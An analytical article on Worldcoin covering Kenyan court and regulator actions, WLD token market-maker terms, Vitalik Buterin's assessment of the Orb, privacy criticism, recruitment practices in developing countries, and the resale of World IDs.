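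Registration did not amount to approval of the scanning. On 30 May 2023 the ODPC wrote that none of the company's legal grounds was adequate and ordered it to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. The company disputed this on 16 June, arguing among other things that facial images were not sensitive data, and scanning was under way at the end of July. On 28 July the ODPC publicly advised Kenyans to be vigilant and to get proper information before a scan, a much milder message than its order to the company.

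The judge, Roselyne Aburili, later called the decision to go ahead in September 2022 "utter defiance" of the June directive. That seems harsh, since the ODPC itself said the directive was to last at most 60 days without a lawful basis, and 83 days had passed. The May 2023 order is much stronger evidence against the company because it had no such time limit.

The suspension also came after most of the Kenyan sign-ups. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports 350,000 registrations in the week after the Kenyan launch. That can't be right if The Block's earlier figure of more than 250,000 sign-ups in Nairobi by December 2022 is correct.

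In August a Nairobi court ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new biometric data until the court had heard a case brought by the ODPC, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). On 5 September the ODPC cancelled the two companies' registrations. It found that users had not validly consented and that transferring their data abroad was therefore unlawful, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023).

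Parliament set up its own inquiry on 21 August and questioned Blania and two other executives, according to Tech Policy Press. The committee's report, issued on 27 September, found that Worldcoin had started operating before it applied for registration, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also recommended that the government block the project's websites, but its recommendations had no legal force of their own. In June 2024 Sharp Daily reported that Kenya had dropped its investigation and cleared the way for Worldcoin to return.

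A separate lawsuit continued. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-rights group, and four other organisations had filed it in the High Court in August 2023. The project replied that people had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, that it had not paid them in ordinary currency, and that it had submitted a risk assessment in June 2022. On 5 May 2025, Justice Aburili ruled against the project. She found that it had made no adequate risk assessment, had moved data abroad without authorisation, and had used the Orb without the approval Kenya requires for communications equipment. The Foundation itself had applied for registration only in July 2023 and had not received it.

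On consent, Aburili reasoned that tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for poor people who did not know their rights. This is partly conjecture about users' feelings, though it fits what some users told reporters in other countries. Her finding that Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf is more damaging, because people who never accepted the terms cannot have consented to them, whatever the reward.

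Aburili barred the project from collecting biometric data in Kenya using consent induced by its cryptocurrency. BayLDA's orders require valid consent, but none of them forbids the reward itself. Aburili also gave the project seven days to destroy the Kenyan data under the ODPC's supervision. The ODPC later said the company had fully erased the iris scans and related data from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*.

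### Argentina, Spain and Hong Kong

Fortune notes that Argentina, one of the trial's main countries, also opened an investigation. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority used the GDPR's emergency power to stop the scanning there. The National Court upheld that order, according to the law firm Letslaw. Hong Kong's regulator ordered Worldcoin to cease operations in May 2024.

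## What market analysts, technologists, privacy groups and the press argued

Regulators could ask only whether Worldcoin handled people's data lawfully. Cryptocurrency investors complained about how few WLD tokens the public could trade in the first week and who held the rest.

### The token and the market makers

The project capped WLD at 10 billion tokens for 15 years. It set aside 75 per cent for the "community", mainly people who sign up, and 25 per cent for insiders: 13.5 per cent for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8 per cent for the initial development team and 1.7 per cent in reserve. The insiders' share had been 20 per cent, and the project attributed the increase to the unexpected cost of building the network and to poor markets, according to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023). Investors and the team could not sell for a year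 and would then receive their tokens gradually over two more. CoinDesk staff in Greece, India, Italy and Britain could not open the page with these figures, although operators were scanning people in London and Bengaluru at the time.

Very little of the token supply could trade at launch. The whitepaper set a maximum of 143 million tokens, of which 43 million were for people verified during the trial. The project lent the other 100 million for three months to five market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell a token so that others can trade it.

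Estimates of the market makers' share range from 70 to 95 per cent because they depend on how many tokens users had claimed. The market makers had borrowed 100 million tokens, or 70 per cent of the planned 143 million. But the app was overloaded on the first day, and most of the trial users' tokens were still unclaimed on 27 July, when Carey (2023) examined the figures for the data firm Kaiko in *Breaking Down Worldcoin's Launch*. Users had claimed only 11 million by then, so the market makers held 100 million of 111 million, or 90 per cent. Matt Batsinelas, the founder of another data firm, Glass Markets, told The Block that the share was "roughly 95%". That would be right if users had claimed about 5 million, which was probably the case earlier in the week.

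At the end of the three months, each firm could return its tokens or buy them at a price that rose with the amount:

price per token = $2.00 + $0.04 × (millions of tokens bought)

A firm buying 12 million tokens would pay $2.48 each, and one buying 28 million would pay $3.12 each. Batsinelas gave this as the range for most of the firms. If the five loans had been equal, at 20 million tokens each, the price would have been $2.80 per token.

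In DL News' *'People can lose a lot of money'*, Batsinelas argued that these terms rewarded the firms for opening the market above their purchase price. If a firm borrowed 12 million tokens and sold them all at $3 on the first day, it would profit whether the price then rose or fell. If the price rose, the firm could settle with the project at $2.48 and keep 52 cents a token. If it fell, the firm could buy tokens back for less and return those. The people who had bought at $3 would bear the risk. Selling that many tokens would have pushed the price down, so a firm could have done this with only part of its loan. But because others held so few tokens, Batsinelas thought the firms could effectively set the price.

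Jeff Dorman, chief investment officer of the asset manager Arca, called the launch strategy "short-sighted and unethical" and wanted market makers, exchanges and venture capitalists held to account for an unfair price. Ari Paul, a co-founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, held a similar view, according to The Block. But Batsinelas told DL News that the firms had done nothing wrong and "just got a sick deal", and that few projects had been so open about their terms.

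The Blockworks opinion piece *Worldcoin isn't as bad as it sounds* classed WLD as a "Sam Coin", a nickname taken from Sam Bankman-Fried. The issuer of such a coin releases only a small fraction of the supply, and the market price of that fraction implies an enormous value for the whole supply. At $2.30 per token, the 111 million WLD in circulation were worth about $255 million, and the full supply of 10 billion was valued at $23 billion.

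Blania replied on The Block's podcast that the project wanted to reach billions of people, so handing out a large share at the start "would be very unfair" to those who came later. He said the market makers were meant to dampen the first rush of interest, so that the price would not jump to $10 and then crash. He added that it was "just not true" that they had an incentive to maintain a certain price, and that anyone could read the contracts online.

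The fairness argument explains why users received so few tokens, but not why the firms needed an option to buy. Blania's denial does not answer the charge either. A firm that had sold early would gain from a fall in the price, so it had good reason to want a high opening but none to maintain the price afterwards. The damping effect on price swings was also weak. Carey found the launch unusually orderly, but offers to buy and sell within 1 per cent of the market price totalled less than $3 million, while the loans were worth about $220 million.

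WLD rose above $3 soon after trading began on 24 July and fell below $2 after a day. It recovered to between $2.20 and $2.30 by Tuesday afternoon and stood at $2.34 on 31 July. FXStreet's *Worldcoin price could bleed with German watchdog's investigation* (2023) gives a high of $5.28 on Binance, the exchange with the most trading. If that figure is right, the market makers failed to prevent the kind of spike Blania said they were there to stop.

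Carey suggested that the loan terms were also meant to anchor the price near $2. At that price, 25 tokens were worth a little more than $50, and Carey argued that people would scan their eyes for that more readily than for tokens worth 10 cents each. Carey inferred this motive from the terms and had no evidence of what the team intended. The anchor was also weaker than Carey implied, because the formula set no minimum price and the firms could return the tokens if the price fell below $2. But the effect Carey described matches the reasons people at the Orbs gave reporters for coming.

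The critics also warned that the supply of new tokens would eventually outstrip demand. EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot* reported a price of $0.47 on 24 October 2026. That was about 80 per cent below WLD's price in its first week, though many things can move a price over three years and new tokens may not fully explain the fall.

### Buterin's assessment of the technology

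Buterin wrote the most careful technical assessment and discussed a draft with the Worldcoin team and a rival project, Proof of Humanity. He worked from the published design and did not test an Orb. His essay names four risks: privacy, accessibility, centralization and security.

Buterin was fairly relaxed about privacy. Someone who scanned a person's eye could compute their iris code and check whether they had signed up, and the code might reveal their sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions. Buterin thought this would leak far less information than street cameras do, and he judged the privacy of storing the codes "sufficient". BayLDA later disagreed about how the project stored them, because it considered what a thief could do with millions of codes over a lifetime. Buterin had been considering what a code reveals by itself. For anyone who wanted more protection, he suggested secure multi-party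 computation, which Worldcoin adopted ten months later.

Billions of people had smartphones, but there were only a few hundred Orbs, which made access difficult. Even with far more factories, he wrote, it would be hard to put an Orb within five kilometres of everyone.

Buterin worried more about centralization. Nobody outside the project could verify that an Orb had no back door, and whoever controlled a back door could create as many fake identities as they liked. Letting other companies make Orbs, as the project planned, would end the monopoly, but a single dishonest or hacked manufacturer could then flood the system with fake identities. The Worldcoin team proposed regular audits of the Orbs, which Buterin compared to inspections of nuclear sites. He suggested recording which Orb had issued each World ID, so that the project could cancel the IDs issued by a bad Orb.

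CryptoNewz's *Worldcoin Addresses Orb's Privacy Concerns with Third-Party Audit* reports that a later outside audit examined the Orb's software as of 8 July 2023 and found that the device kept no personal information except the iris code, which it encrypted and uploaded. This supports the promise about images for users who had declined storage. But Tools for Humanity wrote the claims that guided the audit, and checking one software version cannot rule out an altered device. The audit also provides little information about the server, where the codes were stored in plain text.

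The security risks Buterin listed included hacked phones, 3D-printed fake eyes or faces, people selling their World ID, and a government forcing people to sign up on its behalf. He did not expect much trouble from fakes in the near term, because paying real people to be scanned was cheaper.

He then compared the Orb with two other methods. In one, existing members vouch for newcomers, as in the BrightID project, whose members check each other on video calls. In the other, people use an ordinary phone, as in Proof of Humanity, where applicants upload a video of themselves. These are the ratings from his essay:

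| | Vouching by members | Biometrics on an ordinary phone | Biometrics on special hardware (the Orb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high |
| Accessibility | Fairly low | High | Medium |
| Resistance to central control | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly low |
| Ability to keep out fakes | High, if well run | Low | Medium |

The Orb's high mark for privacy is relative to the alternatives. Proof of Humanity publishes its members' faces, and vouching exposes who knows whom. Buterin wanted to combine the methods instead of choosing one. Biometrics would first verify tens of millions of people, who could then vouch for others. He expected phone checks to withstand AI fakes for only another year or two.

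Buterin argued that without systems to verify that each user is a distinct person, a rich attacker could pose as ten thousand people and take over any online vote. Websites can keep such attackers out by charging for access, which also excludes poor users, or by requiring a passport or credit card, which sacrifices privacy and leaves governments in control. He took seriously the pessimistic view that powerful institutions will turn any identity system into a surveillance tool, so every such system should be obstructed. He replied that obstruction would leave people with no defence against concentrated wealth, and that the institutions which won as a result would be easy for the powerful to capture.

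Others doubted that there was a problem to solve or that Worldcoin would solve it. Molly White wrote in Citation Needed that Worldcoin "doesn't seem to know what problem it's trying to solve". The research firm Forrester accepted the problem but rejected Worldcoin's solution in *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You're A Real Person*. Forrester also could not see how investors would get their money back, although the head of product had told the Financial Times that the project "will make money".

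### Privacy and power

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, called Worldcoin "a potential privacy nightmare" on launch day. A statement by its lawyer Jake Wiener accused the project of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to hand over biometrics they can never change, which the company might misuse or thieves might steal (EPIC, 2023). Worldcoin answered that it did not hold a mass collection of biometrics from everyone who had used an Orb, according to Biometric Update. This was true of the images if most users had declined storage, as the company said, but not of the iris codes, which the server kept for every person it accepted.

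EPIC also objected that Worldcoin wanted to become the world's default digital ID "without democratic buy-in". This objection goes beyond privacy, and better cryptography would not resolve it. As long as World ID is optional, a flaw in it hurts only the people who sign up. If employers, banks and websites came to expect it, people would find it hard to refuse a scan, and a private company would have set the terms. In July 2023 few services asked for a World ID, so the concern was about the project's ambitions.

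Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, criticised digital ID systems in general for increasing state control. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, joked about a similar fear: "Visit the Orb or the Orb will visit you". Benzinga noted that Dorsey had not explained his criticism. Buterin had also considered government coercion, describing border posts that scan travellers' eyes and register them with keys the government holds. He thought this would be hard to prevent outright, but believed a project could make such coercion easier to detect and could disable the devices used for it.

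Critics quoted by The Conversation said Altman was "simply profiting from both AI's problem and solution", because his company OpenAI was building the AI that supposedly made World ID necessary. His involvement in both gives people a reason to check his account of the danger against someone else's, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that World ID wouldn't work. Buterin, who did not have Altman's role at OpenAI, also expected AI to make people hard to distinguish from bots.

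Outside the company, support was mostly qualified in this way. In a column the day after the launch, Fortune (2023) listed ways the project might go wrong, including a corrupt employee altering an Orb to record people's data, but also reported Buterin's view that it was a worthy attempt at a very hard problem. Worldcoin was less guarded. A spokesperson called privacy "the bedrock on which Worldcoin is built" in Context's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin collects biometrics in Mexico*.

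### How Worldcoin had recruited in poorer countries

Evidence for EPIC's remark about bribing the poor had appeared the year before. Guo and Renaldi (2022), reporting for MIT Technology Review, interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway who had worked for Worldcoin, been scanned or been approached. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia, interviewed Blania and sent the company seven pages of findings and questions. By March 2022 the project had scanned 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing.

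They found "wide gaps" between the company's talk of privacy and what users experienced. In December 2021 the mother of Iyus Ruswandi, a furniture maker in West Java, woke him to go to what she understood was a handout of social aid. He found a long queue at an Islamic school, where some people had waited since six in the morning, and Worldcoin's representatives could not tell him what the giveaway was for. The school's head said a local official had paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each person scanned. The money came from the company that ran Worldcoin's operations in Indonesia, and at least some officials took payment to promote the sign-ups. In Sudan, operators ran a competition for AirPods that drew about 20,000 sign-ups. A metro guard in Chile ticked a box accepting terms in English, which he could not read.

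Worldcoin paid its operators by the number of people they signed up. Bryan Mtembei, a recent engineering graduate in Kenya, earned 50 shillings (44 cents) per scan and said his only instruction had been to bring in more people. None of the users interviewed had been clearly told that they were test subjects whose images would train the Orb's algorithms.

Blania admitted to some "friction" and attributed it to the company's youth. The company called most of the examples isolated incidents, said that operators were independent contractors, and opened an inquiry into the payments to officials. It also said it was moving away from paying operators per sign-up.

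Thirty-five interviews cannot show how common deception was among 450,000 people. But paying operators per scan gave them the same reason to hurry everywhere, which makes it hard to accept that the deception was "isolated". The company also admitted that its app did not link to its consent form until late 2021, at least a year after testing began. Three years later, the Kenyan High Court reached a similar conclusion about consent, based on separate evidence.

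The company had told Guo and Renaldi that within weeks everyone would be able to sign up without sharing any biometric data with it. When Worldcoin launched 15 months later, the Orb still sent every iris code to the server.

In August 2023 MIT Technology Review asked Guo what had changed at Worldcoin. Blania had said that the company had reformed its practices, but according to the magazine's *Worldcoin just officially launched. Here's why it's already being investigated*, the company had stopped some of the worst recruiting tactics and gave few other specifics. A spokesperson said the project complied with the law and would never sell users' personal data, but Guo pointed out that there was only the company's word for this. She had seen no sign that it had stopped training its algorithms on users' data. The consent form at the launch supports this, since it invited users to hand over their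 images for training. It was also unclear whether Worldcoin had deleted the trial users' images before the launch, as it had told the magazine it would.

### World IDs for sale and stolen logins

On the critics' claims about fraud, Fortune (2023) reported a week after the launch that thieves had stolen some Orb operators' login details and that World IDs were on sale on the black market. Worldcoin said it had upgraded its security in response.

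A person could sell a World ID without any hacking by going to an Orb and holding up the buyer's QR code. The server accepted the registration because the seller's iris was new, and the buyer's key was then verified as belonging to a unique human. Anyone who did this with a hundred sellers controlled a hundred supposedly unique identities, and the privacy protections made it hard for a website to notice. Buterin wrote that such sales seemed to be happening already, and that most people had never heard of proof of personhood and would hold up a stranger's code for $30.

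Some Kenyans had no easy way to cash in their WLD, and a Worldcoin agent told Quartz that fraudsters in the crowd were giving new users 1,000 shillings ($7) for tokens worth about $60. These users kept their World IDs but lost most of the reward many had queued for.

Buterin proposed addressing the sale of IDs by letting people return to an Orb and register again, which would cancel the old ID. Few buyers would pay much for an ID the seller could cancel the next day. But this works only if people know about the option and have an Orb nearby, and in 2022 Worldcoin had confirmed to Guo and Renaldi that a user who lost an account could not recover it by being scanned again.

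The trade in verified accounts continued after the launch. CoinGape reported that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, later posted a screenshot of accounts offered from $0.50 each. If the offers were genuine, one buyer could have bought a thousand accounts, each meant to represent a different person, for as little as $500.
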